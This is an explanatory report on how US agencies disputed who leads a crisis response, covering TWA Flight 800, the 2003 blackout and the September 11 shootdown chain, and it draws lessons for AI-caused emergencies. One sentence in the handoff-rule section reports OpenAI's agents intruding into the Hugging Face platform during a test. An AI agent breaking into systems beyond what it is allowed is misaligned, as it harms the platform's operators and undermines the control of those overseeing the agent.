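# Lead-agency disputes in past US crises and what they reveal for AI shocks

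## How the United States decides which agency leads in an emergency

In a US emergency, the lead agency is the federal agency formally responsible for coordinating the government's response. The role exists because American law divides emergency powers among agencies by subject. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates terrorism, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responds to chemical releases, the Department of Health and Human Services handles medical emergencies, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) organizes disaster relief. A poison gas attack on a city would involve all four, each with its own staff, budget and legal duties.

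Someone then has to decide which agency leads. In several American crises since the 1990s, it was unclear which agency was in charge, two agencies disagreed about it, or the lead changed during the response. Each crisis raises the same questions: who was supposed to lead, who actually did, what problems the confusion caused, and what the government changed afterwards. These questions matter for artificial intelligence because an AI system that did harm in banks, hospitals and power plants on the same day would also involve several departments at once.

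### What a lead agency can and cannot do

In federal practice, a lead agency mostly coordinates other agencies rather than commanding them. The U.S. Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), an agreement among the FBI, FEMA and five other departments and agencies, contains some of the most explicit definitions. It defines coordinating as keeping information moving among the officials who need it to do their part. A lead agency therefore sets up joint operations centers, works out objectives and priorities with the other agencies, forecasts what the response will need, and acts as the federal spokesperson.

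A lead agency generally cannot give orders to other agencies. Under the 2001 plan, other agencies had to support the FBI's commander at the scene, but each kept operational control of the people and equipment it sent. Bob Roller, FEMA's national planning chief, explains in Domestic Preparedness that one cabinet secretary cannot direct another's work because each department's emergency powers are limited in scope.

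Legal authority is the power to do a particular thing, such as quarantining a neighborhood or searching a house. It stays with whichever body the law gave it to, no matter who leads. Under the plan, for example, every agency kept its existing authority, and state and local health officials were expected to impose any quarantine. An agency can therefore lead a response without controlling some of the most important decisions.

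A lead agency with no spare money may also struggle to get help that it has the right to request. Outside counterterrorism, an agency that wants another's help commonly pays for it under the Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy services from one another. In counterterrorism, the Clinton White House's *U.S. Policy on Counterterrorism* (1995), usually known as Presidential Decision Directive 39, required agencies to bear the costs of their own participation unless the president ordered otherwise.

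The president can direct all the departments, but the committees that work for the president often cannot. Directive 39 gave sensitive terrorism questions to a Coordinating Sub-Group of senior officials but explicitly denied it any authority to direct agencies.

### Where the lead comes from

An agency can become the lead through a statute, a presidential directive, its assignment to an industry, or a decision the president makes during the emergency.

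Statutes are the firmest basis for an agency's claim to lead, because a president cannot repeal one by memorandum. Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration exclusive responsibility for coordinating law enforcement in hijackings and made FEMA the coordinator of federal disaster relief.

Presidential directives are written instructions to the executive branch. They are quicker to issue than laws and easier for the next president to replace, but they cannot take away a power that Congress has granted. Directive 39 gave the lead for terrorism at home to the Justice Department, acting through the FBI. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (2003) gave the secretary of homeland security a coordinating role in large domestic incidents, and Presidential Policy Directive 41 (2016) names lead agencies for significant cyber incidents. Not everyone who has to follow a directive can read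 it. The full text of Presidential Decision Directive-62 (1998), which reaffirmed the FBI's and FEMA's roles in handling terrorism, was secret, and state and local officials had only an unclassified abstract.

Assignment by industry works differently. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water and communications, and each has a sector risk management agency, the federal department that works with its companies. The Department of Energy has energy and the EPA has water, as SecurityWeek reported when the White House renewed the arrangement in 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the renewal added no new sectors, so AI has none of its own. The law gives these agencies less authority than their title suggests. The section of the U.S. Code on them uses verbs such as support, assess, recommend and facilitate. During an incident,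 the agency's job is to support the response in coordination with the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Energy may well know more than anyone else in government about a failing pipeline or grid, but this statute does not put it in charge of the response.

The president can also choose a lead agency once an emergency has begun. In July 1980 President Carter refused Missouri's request for a disaster declaration over a lethal heat wave, but still told FEMA's director to coordinate the federal response. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) describes that episode and the modern procedure, which President Obama set out in Presidential Policy Directive 44 in November 2016. The president may designate a lead agency, or the agencies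 involved may agree on one. According to Roller, the directive was meant to give the lead to the agency with the most statutory authority over the type of incident, and to have that agency appoint a senior official, set objectives and speak to the public. The directive was never classified, but the government at first gave it to only a few departments, so many officials who were supposed to carry it out had no access to it.

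Several of these arrangements are provisional because a March 2025 executive order put Directives 5 and 44 and the 2024 infrastructure memorandum under review (*Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, 2025). In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described both directives as the guidance for incidents of this kind.

### The Stafford Act

The Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act is the main exception to the rule that agencies can only ask one another for help. Under the act, the president declares an emergency or a major disaster, almost always after the affected state's governor requests it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023) explains that federal aid is supplementary and that state and local governments still lead.

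A major disaster declaration also lets the president direct any federal agency to support the relief effort "with or without reimbursement", according to the U.S. Code's *General Federal assistance* section. The parallel section for emergencies, which OpenJurist reproduces, has the same wording. FEMA uses this power through mission assignments, which are specific jobs it gives other agencies and pays for from the Disaster Relief Fund. Most lead agencies cannot both assign work to other agencies and pay them for it.

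Whether an event qualifies depends on definitions that Congress rewrote in 1988. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City received a major disaster declaration. The emergency category is much wider and covers any occasion on which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. A software failure that shut down hospitals without causing a fire, flood or explosion would probably not be a major disaster, but a president could declare it an emergency.

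The president can decline to declare an emergency. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled roughly 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Alaska asked for an emergency declaration and President George H. W. Bush refused. The mayor of Valdez told Congress that the officials concerned saw no way for FEMA to get involved because they regarded the spill as man-made. FEMA can still take part without a declaration. The president can make it the coordinator, as Carter did in the 1980 heat wave, or it can support another agency. After a train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, FEMA sent a team to support the EPA.

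### Incident command and unified command

Fire chiefs and police commanders at the scene work under a separate system called incident command. FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces it to California firefighting in the 1970s. One incident commander, usually from the local fire or police department, runs the scene. The sections under the commander handle operations, planning, logistics and finance, and they grow or shrink with the incident.

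When several agencies have legal responsibilities at the same scene, a unified command replaces the single commander. Officials from each agency share a command post and set joint objectives, but each still commands their own people. Under the 2001 plan, the senior FBI representative would join the local fire, police and medical chiefs in this group rather than take over the scene from them.

Unified command depends on the officials being able to agree and on the incident having a defined site. The 2001 plan acknowledges that a biological attack might have no such site and might spread across several states, and much the same is true of an attack on computer networks.

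### Crisis and consequence management in 2001

The rule in force at the start of 2001 divided responsibility for handling a terrorist attack between two lead agencies. The FBI led crisis management, which meant preventing or stopping the attack and catching the attackers. FEMA led consequence management, which meant protecting the public, restoring essential services and providing relief. Directive 39 set the policy in 1995, and the interagency plan turned it into procedure. Several Clinton appointees signed the plan shortly before President George W. Bush took office in January, according to Government Executive's *Agencies adopt plan to fight domestic terrorism* (2001).

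To avoid having two leaders, the government also named one overall lead. The FBI held that role from the beginning, with FEMA in support, until the attorney general transferred it to FEMA. The plan allowed the transfer only after law enforcement had met its goals, no further immediate threat existed, and federal crisis management was no longer needed. Under Directive 39, the president could also appoint a personal representative to oversee recovery from a mass-casualty attack.

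The two halves overlapped even in the plan's definitions, which put public health and safety under both. Federal agencies had primary authority to stop terrorism, while states and cities had primary authority over its consequences.

This would cause trouble in a chemical attack, for example. Suppose someone releases a nerve agent in a subway station during the morning rush. Fire crews want to strip the victims, hose them down and get them to hospital. The FBI wants the victims' clothing and the residue on the platform, because the attacker is at large and may have a second canister. FEMA and the city want to name the chemical so that people who went home feeling ill will seek treatment. Investigators want to withhold that detail to test confessions and tips. By afternoon the mayor wants the station scrubbed and the trains running, but scrubbing will destroy evidence.

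The U.S. Government plan partly answers this question by ranking priorities. Saving life is first, preventing further attacks second, public information fifth, restoring services sixth, and catching and prosecuting the perpetrators seventh. This ranking settles the dispute over the hoses in favor of the fire crews. The dispute over the announcement is harder to settle because both agencies can reasonably claim priority. FEMA can point out that public information outranks prosecution, and the FBI can reply that finding this attacker is how to prevent the next attack, which outranks both.

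The plan also generally gave priority to consequence management once a weapon of mass destruction had gone off. But the FBI kept the overall lead until the threat was over, so for the first hours or days the lead agency's own work would generally have had lower priority. If the two efforts competed for scarce federal resources, the plan relied on the FBI commander and the senior FEMA official to find an immediate solution or get one from their superiors. That could probably have worked if the two were experienced and trusted each other. *Combating Terrorism*, published in September 2001 by GAO, Congress's audit office, has a chapter arguing that overall leadership and coordination needed to be centralized and clarified.

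The FBI kept its half of the arrangement after the 2003 reorganization that created the Department of Homeland Security. The National Response Plan's *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004) still gave the attorney general the lead for criminal investigations of terrorism.

### Four kinds of dispute

Disputes over the lead take four forms, and they call for different remedies.

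Sometimes two agencies claim the lead, often both with a legal basis, because the event fits two rules. Conflicting plans can cause similar trouble even when everyone accepts the same leader. During the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the federal plan for oil spills ran from the top down, while the general framework for disasters ran from the bottom up. Admiral Thad Allen, the national incident commander, concluded that trying to reconcile them during a disaster would probably worsen the response.

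In other cases no agency claims the lead. No statute clearly covers the event, the president has not yet chosen an agency, and each department can sincerely believe the problem is mainly another's responsibility. Roller writes that after the September 11 attacks, nobody had clear responsibility for coordinating the response to a large incident that did not qualify under the Stafford Act.

A third possibility is that everyone knows which agency leads, but that agency lacks the power to do it. This happens when an agency is responsible for coordinating others but can't command them, and naming the leader more clearly doesn't solve the problem. It helps if the leader has money, authority to assign tasks to other agencies, or a president who is visibly prepared to back its requests.

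Finally, the lead agency can change during an emergency. The change usually depends on a question of fact, such as whether an explosion was an accident or a bomb, and agencies have to start work before anyone knows the answer. By the time the answer is known, the agency that started is already handling the evidence, witnesses and press statements, and it may not agree that the facts have changed.

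## Who leads before the cause is known, from TWA Flight 800 to the 2003 blackout

Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island on the evening of July 17, 1996, twelve minutes after leaving New York's Kennedy airport, killing all 230 people on board. The crew had sent no distress call, and most of the wreckage lay on the sea floor, about 120 feet down. Accident investigators would handle a mechanical failure, and the FBI would handle a bomb or missile attack. The FBI took 16 months to conclude that it had found no evidence of a crime, and during that time it and the accident investigators investigated the same wreckage.

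### Two agencies with a legal claim

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety improvements. Its investigators try to find out what failed so that regulators and manufacturers can fix other aircraft. The FBI investigates whether anyone committed a crime, and it needs evidence that can prove the crime in court.

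Both the Board and the FBI had legal authority to investigate. In 1981 Congress had given the Board's accident investigations priority over those of other federal agencies, to reduce duplicate inquiries. But other statutes made the FBI responsible for investigating terrorism and the destruction of aircraft. A 1973 agreement between the two agencies allowed the FBI to run a criminal investigation at the same time as the Board's whenever the FBI's preliminary work showed that one was needed.

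In May 1999, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Charles Grassley held a hearing on how this had worked. The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), is hostile to the FBI in tone but includes the bureau's full defense. Lewis Schiliro, who by then ran the FBI's New York office, agreed that the Board leads until someone determines that a crime has occurred, and added that officials had to look at each case individually.

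The FBI had good reasons to suspect an attack. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in Manhattan for plotting to blow up twelve American airliners at once, and he had already killed a passenger while testing a bomb. Several witnesses described flare-like objects rising into the sky. Within two days, missile specialists from the Defense Intelligence Agency were joining FBI interviews, and they reported that many of the descriptions were very consistent with a shoulder-launched missile. If a missile had brought down the plane, the attackers might still be at large under the flight path of one of the country's busiest airports.

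The FBI also had far more people. Henry Hughes, a senior Board investigator, estimated that FBI agents and others outnumbered Board staff in the main hangar by about 100 to one. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he partly blamed his own agency, complaining that the Board's vice chairman, who was in charge at the scene, never came to the daily progress meetings and gave away the Board's authority. The FBI's lead therefore owed at least as much to its numbers and the Board's weak management as to any legal ruling.

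### Witnesses, wreckage and photographs

The FBI controlled the witness interviews. Schiliro testified that the FBI had offered, from the morning after the crash, to let Board staff take part in all of them, but in practice the Board's access was poor. In November 1996 the FBI agreed to let it read summaries with the names removed and conduct a small number of interviews. The Board did not get the witnesses' identities until April 1998. It then decided that too much time had passed to interview them again, so its analysis of what people saw depended largely on criminal investigators' notes.

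The two agencies shared the wreckage, which went to a former aircraft plant at Calverton, Long Island. The FBI guarded the building and treated every piece as possible evidence. Board investigators told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI often handled the evidence badly. Hughes saw an agent hammering a piece of wreckage flat. Victims' clothing grew moldy and lost its value as evidence after a refrigerated truck ran out of fuel. Frank Zakar, a Board metallurgist, could not get a written list of the items the FBI had sent to its Washington laboratory.

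Photography caused a more basic conflict. At first the FBI allowed only its own photographers to work in the hangar, and it insisted on developing all the film because any negative might become trial evidence. Zakar and his supervisor, Michael Marx, never received some of the pictures they needed. The agencies later agreed that Board staff could take photographs if they wore red vests. Schiliro accepted that Zakar should have received his prints and could not explain why he hadn't.

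Much of this was avoidable even with two investigations under way. Hughes, a former police officer, pointed out that evidence should be handled in basically the same way at a crime scene and an accident scene. A common evidence log would have served both agencies, but Board staff and other parties asked for one for months without success.

Schiliro did not dispute that there had been some mistakes among more than a million pieces of wreckage, but he also described how the FBI had helped the Board. The FBI provided communications, security and labor, and it hired four scallop trawlers to rake the sea floor for six months after the divers had stopped. The searchers recovered about 96 percent of the aircraft. He said the FBI also pushed to reconstruct 92 feet of the fuselage over the objections of many senior Board managers.

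### The laboratory tests and the announcements

In August 1996 FBI chemists three times found traces of high explosive on the wreckage of TWA Flight 800. William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist, inspected those spots and saw no blast damage. He compared the aircraft to a cardboard box that had explosive residue inside but whose sides had not even bulged.

Tobin testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI investigation, was convinced that the traces proved there had been a bomb and seemed about to announce it. Tobin warned him that the metallurgy would not support such an announcement. Donald Kerr, who became head of the FBI laboratory the following year, described a careful process in which senior scientists gave their views. The FBI's public statements on August 23 and August 30 disclosed the traces but added that the FBI could not conclude that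 an explosive device had brought the aircraft down. This caution is consistent with both accounts, since Tobin's warning may have prompted it.

In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revealed a likely source of the traces. Police in St. Louis had used the same aircraft to train bomb-sniffing dogs five weeks before the crash.

By the middle of that month, according to Tobin, the bomb technicians, the Board and the FBI's metallurgists almost all agreed that the wreckage showed no bomb or missile damage. The criminal investigation continued for another 14 months. Board witnesses attributed this to a fixation on bombs and missiles. Schiliro replied that the government had no data on what a missile strike does to a Boeing 747, so investigators could not be sure what to look for. He argued that an aggressive investigation was necessary whether the chance of a crime was 10 percent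 or 90 percent.

The Board's position gave the FBI some support. In June 1997 the Board's chairman, Jim Hall, told Congress that it was still pursuing six possible causes, including a missile exploding nearby and a small explosive charge. Tobin explained that the Board was convinced early on that the center fuel tank had exploded but didn't know what had ignited it, so it had to keep other possibilities open. Deciding who should lead is generally difficult for this reason. Investigators can often show fairly soon that there is no sign of an attack, but they may have to find the real cause to rule one out completely, and that can take years.

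### The dispute over a safety warning

The most serious accusation against the FBI was that it had withheld information about a danger to other aircraft. In January 1997, fire investigators from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which was helping with the case, completed a report that concluded fuel vapor in the center tank had exploded, probably because of a fault in the fuel gauge system.

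Andrew Vita, a senior ATF official, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the FBI was reluctant to accept the report when ATF delivered it in March. In his notes from the time, Vita wrote that perhaps 100 similar aircraft in the United States had the same configuration, and that ATF was under orders not to release the information. Kallstrom considered the report unsolicited and premature. The FBI maintained that Kallstrom had sent the Board a copy on March 17, and it produced an unsigned file copy of the covering letter. The Board had no record of receiving it.

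Grassley suggested that the FBI had a motive, since prosecutors would have to give the defense any government report blaming a mechanical fault if the FBI ever charged someone with bombing the aircraft. Schiliro partly confirmed this, explaining that the FBI wanted its information to be consistent with a final conclusion in case a criminal defendant emerged. Safety investigators have the opposite incentive, because an early warning about a probable fault could prevent another explosion.

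The quarrel probably did not delay the main safety warning. Vita's investigators told him that the Board's staff had worked with them and already knew the substance of the report. The Board had also issued recommendations about 747 center fuel tanks on December 13, 1996, before ATF finished its report. An FBI agent privately called the recommendations premature and ill-timed, but Schiliro denied that the FBI had tried to stop them. The Board did not need the FBI's permission because it still had its own legal authority.

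It is harder to judge whether the FBI slowed the search for the cause. Grassley believed it had. Vita, one of the main witnesses against the bureau, thought it would be unfair to say so without knowing what intelligence the FBI had. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1999), a senator defended Kallstrom on different grounds, arguing that millions of Americans had assumed a bomb or missile was responsible and that the government had to show them it was doing everything possible to catch the perpetrators.

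### What the Board concluded

The FBI ended its active investigation in November 1997, after more than 7,000 interviews. The NTSB adopted its final report, *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000), on August 23, 2000, more than four years after the crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary (2001), a short circuit outside the center tank had probably sent excess voltage through the fuel gauge wiring into the tank, where it ignited a mixture of fuel vapor and air.

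Tests during the investigation showed how fuel gauge wiring that had passed its safety checks could still produce a spark. The manufacturer had shown that the wiring would not spark even at the highest voltage on the aircraft, but only when the parts were clean. With metal filings, corrosion or other conductive debris in the gaps of a fuel probe, a spark needed much less voltage, and an ordinary short circuit could supply enough. According to the NTSB, the FAA responded to such findings by proposing safety reviews of the fuel systems on 35 certified aircraft designs.

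### The handoff rule

Tobin regarded the Flight 800 dispute as an aberration after 25 years of good cooperation between the FBI and the Board. He recommended that in future the FBI send a metallurgist to work alongside the Board and add more people only if the evidence justified it. In 1999 the Board proposed changing the law to define "accident" to include intentional damage. The FBI strongly objected in its answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee because the change would have given the Board priority and control of the wreckage even after an obvious bombing.

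In November 2000, Congress chose a compromise, a rule in section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code that works in stages.

The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation starts with priority over those of other agencies. Other agencies may take part in the Board's investigation, but not in its decision about the probable cause. If a federal law enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and notifies the Board, the Board must work with that agency to preserve the evidence, but it still has priority at this point.

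Only the attorney general can shift priority from the Board to the FBI. To do so, the attorney general must consult the Board's chair, determine that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, and notify the Board. The Board must then give up priority, but it may continue its own investigation.

In 1996, this law would have required a named official to decide which agency led and to tell the Board, though the same agency might still have led. The test requires only a reasonable indication that a crime may have occurred, and the witness accounts and the Yousef trial could well have met it in the first week. The law also has no procedure for returning priority to the Board when the suspicion fades, which was the main problem with Flight 800 after September 1996. Nor does it specify how the agencies should share film, laboratory results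 or witnesses.

The first major test of the rule came within a year, when the FBI led the investigation of the four hijackings of September 11, 2001. The Board provided technical help and did not determine a probable cause. Two months later, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Queens, New York, killing 265 people. Many people feared another attack, but the Board kept the lead while the FBI stood ready to take over. The Board eventually found that the first officer's excessive use of the rudder had broken off the tail fin. In 2018, when an airline ground worker stole a passenger plane near Seattle and crashed it, the FBI led and the Board assisted. The cause was fairly clear from the start on September 11 and in Seattle, so Flight 587 is better evidence that the Board can keep the lead when people suspect terrorism.

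The rule applies only to transport accidents, and its criterion depends on human intent. It would be hard to apply to an event such as the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

### The blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, about 50 million people lost power across parts of eight northeastern and midwestern states and Ontario. The September 11 attacks had happened less than two years before, and a computer worm called Blaster had begun spreading worldwide three days before the blackout, so both a physical attack and a cyberattack seemed possible.

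Officials dismissed terrorism almost immediately, and President George W. Bush told reporters on the evening of the blackout that it was not a terrorist act. He was right, but he spoke well before investigators could have proved it. Nobody yet knew the cause. Canadian officials blamed lightning at a power plant in New York State and then trouble at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and American officials denied both.

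The next day Bush and Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, agreed to set up a joint task force. Despite the recent Directive 5, the American co-chair was the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, rather than the secretary of homeland security. His counterpart was Canada's minister of natural resources, Herb Dhaliwal.

The task force assigned the possible causes to separate working groups. Engineers and energy regulators reconstructed how the grid failed, and nuclear regulators studied what happened at the reactors. A security group, led on the American side by the Department of Homeland Security, looked for evidence of sabotage or hacking. The security group used intelligence and law enforcement information and the engineers' working documents. It found no evidence that attackers had caused the blackout or that worms or viruses had contributed, and it rejected a claim of responsibility made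 in al-Qaeda's name.

Software did play an important part. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning the operators. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The operators did not understand how serious the problem was, because their screens showed no new alarms. Another major line failed at about 4:06 p.m., and the failures spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting power to part of the Cleveland and Akron area in time could have prevented the wider blackout.

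The manufacturer, General Electric, needed weeks of testing to find the bug. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes run with a particular timing. Both processes were able to change the same data at once, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The software did not make the lines fail, and the blackout's other causes included poor tree trimming, weak monitoring by the regional grid coordinator and FirstEnergy's limited understanding of its own system.

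Utilities and regional grid operators, which owned or controlled the equipment, led the restoration. They had to restart power plants and reconnect areas in a careful order to avoid another collapse. New York City had its power back by the following night. The federal government had a smaller role. Abraham used emergency powers to allow a new undersea cable to carry electricity between Connecticut and Long Island, and Bush later declared a Stafford Act emergency in New York. No federal agency needed to take charge of the grid, so agencies had little to fight over.

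The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. In 2005, Congress created a system to make them mandatory, but the government did little to address who should lead before the cause of a crisis is known.

### Why the blackout caused less conflict

The joint task force was one reason the blackout investigation was calmer. Its engineers and security officials reported to the same two chairs, who could settle disagreements between the two groups. At Calverton, the Board and the FBI had separate chains of command, and no official below the president had clear authority over both.

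The blackout evidence was also easier to share, because investigators could copy control room logs and telephone recordings and give them to every group at once. In the Flight 800 investigation, a piece of fuselage could be in only one place at a time, so the FBI and the Board had to agree on who would handle it first and which laboratory would get it. Vita told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the choice of lead agency often determines where evidence goes for testing, and he urged agencies to agree on these matters before an incident.

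Bush's early statement reduced the pressure for a large criminal investigation, but relying on the same approach in another crisis would be risky. The task force had months to check his judgment and happened to confirm it. If officials had known on the first evening that a utility's alarm system had silently stopped working three days after the Blaster outbreak, they would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

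## The FAA, NORAD and the authority to shoot down airliners on September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers took over four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and crashed the fourth in a field in Pennsylvania. Roughly 3,000 people died. The first takeover, at about 8:14 a.m., and the last crash, at 10:03, were 109 minutes apart. Anyone trying to stop one of these aircraft had minutes to act, far less than the months the FBI and the accident investigators had to argue over Flight 800.

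On paper, it was fairly clear that the FAA was the lead agency for hijackings, and the division of responsibilities between the FBI and FEMA did not cover airspace. But the FAA had no fighter jets of its own and depended on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian military command, which controlled them. An order to shoot down an airliner had to come from the president and the secretary of defense.

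The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, reconstructed the morning from tapes, radar data and logs in the first chapter of its 2004 report.

### The hijacking protocol

The protocol for getting military help had five steps:

1. The pilot would tell an air traffic controller about the hijacking, either by radio or by setting the aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity and altitude, to the code 7500.
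2. The controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
3. The FAA's hijack coordinator would ask the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon for an escort aircraft.
4. The Pentagon center would seek approval from the office of the secretary of defense.
5. If the office approved, orders would go down through NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and its continental headquarters in Florida to a regional sector, which would launch the fighters.

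The fighters' job was to follow the airliner from five miles behind, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue. The protocol did not provide for intercepting it.

This procedure made sense only if the aircraft was easy to find, the hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, and officials had time to consult. Past experience supported all three assumptions. According to the 9/11 Commission, controllers and the military had last worked together on a hijacking in 1993, and that hijacking lasted 11 hours and ended peacefully at Kennedy airport.

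General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Commission that law, policy and practice had all focused the military on threats from outside the country, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. NORAD had cut its bases with fighters on alert from 26 during the Cold War to seven, each with two aircraft ready. The northeast sector, which covered all four hijacked flights, had two of these bases, Otis in Massachusetts and Langley in Virginia.

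Some officials had considered a suicide attack by air before 2001. In the scenario for a 1998 White House exercise, terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Military officials said they could send fighters from Langley Air Force Base but would need orders from the executive to shoot the jet down.

### What the FAA knew and when the military heard

The times below come from the Commission's first chapter. The last column shows how much warning the northeast sector had before each crash.

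| Flight | FAA staff first suspected a hijacking | Northeast sector heard | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46:40, North Tower | About 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03:11, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 9:21 | 9:34, but only that it was missing | 9:37:46, Pentagon | None of a hijacking; under 4 minutes that it was missing |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03:11, Pennsylvania | None; the call came 4 minutes after the crash |

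The 9:21 entry for American 77 is the least certain. The chapter describes FAA staff fearing a hijacking by then, but the 9/11 Commission wrote in a note that there is no evidence the FAA recognized one before the crash.

The military got its nine minutes of warning about American 11 because staff at the FAA's Boston Center went outside the protocol. Managers there reported the hijacking through the agency's chain of command, and headquarters knew of it by 8:32, but nobody at headquarters asked the Pentagon for fighters. Boston's staff then sought help themselves, trying a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert and reaching NORAD's northeast sector at 8:38. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch. Arnold recalled telling him to go ahead and "we'll get authorities later". The Otis fighters took off at 8:53,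 about six minutes after American 11 crashed, and circled off Long Island because they had no target.

The New York controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11 and did not notice for several minutes that United 175's transponder code had changed. A manager tried to alert the regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft and refused to be disturbed.

American 77 vanished from controllers' screens in Indianapolis at 8:56. The controllers did not know about the other hijackings and assumed it had crashed, so they asked the Air Force and the West Virginia police to look for the wreckage. The plane flew toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes. NORAD's northeast sector learned it was missing only because someone there phoned another FAA center about American 11.

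Of the four hijacked flights, United 93 gave the FAA the most time to act. At 9:32 a Cleveland controller heard a hijacker say there was a bomb on board, and headquarters knew within two minutes. At about 9:36 Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base. The FAA's national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, replied that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 Herndon told headquarters that somebody would probably have to decide about fighters in the next ten minutes. The official on the line answered that "everybody just left the room". Two senior officials were still discussing fighters at 9:53, according to a tape, although neither later remembered it. Headquarters never asked for military help, and at 10:03 the hijackers crashed the aircraft as passengers fought to get into the cockpit.

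The military heard about American 11 slightly sooner than it had heard about a private jet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart, which stopped answering controllers in October 1999. Some critics compared the two cases and thought NORAD had been unusually slow on September 11. The 9/11 Commission found that the delay between the last normal transmission and the military hearing about the aircraft was 25 minutes for American 11 and 28 minutes for Stewart's jet.

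### Three conference calls and a phantom aircraft

The FAA, the White House and the Defense Department each set up a conference call before 9:30 to coordinate the response. Until at least 10:00, none of the calls included the right officials from both the FAA and the military.

The FAA's call began at about 9:20. A Pentagon officer joined but listened only occasionally because he found the information sporadic and of little value. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head, was frustrated to learn later that the military had not been on the line.

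Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism official, ran a video conference from 9:25. FAA leaders joined at 9:40, but nobody managing the military response took part during the first hour. The video link did not reach the part of the Pentagon command center where officers were handling the crisis.

The Pentagon's own call began at 9:29. The officer in charge asked the FAA for an update and got no answer, because nobody had added the FAA to the call. The Pentagon had no preset conference for a terrorist attack inside the country, and operators had equipment problems and were missing secure phone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, after all four aircraft had crashed, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision makers. One witness described the White House and Pentagon calls as "competing venues for command and control and decisionmaking".

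Meanwhile, at 9:21, Boston Center mistakenly told the northeast sector that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. The plane had hit the North Tower 34 minutes earlier. Boston had heard the false report from FAA headquarters, and the Commission never identified its original source. On the Pentagon call, the officer in charge announced that the report was confirmed, and NORAD then repeated it. If an FAA official had been on the call, they might have corrected the mistake, although it had come from the FAA.

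The northeast sector sent the Langley fighters after this phantom aircraft, and they took off at 9:30. The order did not include the target's location, and the pilots followed a standard departure plan that took them east over the ocean instead of north toward Baltimore. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the fighters were about 150 miles away.

### The shootdown order

An order to use force normally goes from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the military commander. On September 11 the secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, went to the Pentagon parking lot to help the rescue effort and did not join the Pentagon call until shortly before 10:30. President Bush had left a school in Florida and was in the air, and his line to the White House shelter kept cutting out. Vice President Dick Cheney, in the shelter, became the main link between the president and the military.

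Cheney entered the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. He and Bush told the Commission that the president had approved shooting down hijacked aircraft in a call soon afterward. Condoleezza Rice and one other person in the room remembered Cheney speaking to the president around then, and Rice recalled part of the conversation. No document records the call, and two people taking notes nearby did not write it down, but the surviving records are incomplete.

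Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed immediately, and agreed again a few minutes later. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service was relying on a projection of its path. Joshua Bolten, a White House aide who had not heard of any earlier approval, suggested checking with the president. Cheney called Bush at 10:18, and Bush confirmed the authorization.

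The order's wording changed as it moved down the chain of command. Between 10:14 and 10:19 a White House officer told the Pentagon that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. At 10:31 Arnold had his staff send the order through NORAD's instant messaging system. His version allowed pilots to shoot down suspicious aircraft that did not respond. This was a much looser condition, since an airliner with a broken radio would also meet it.

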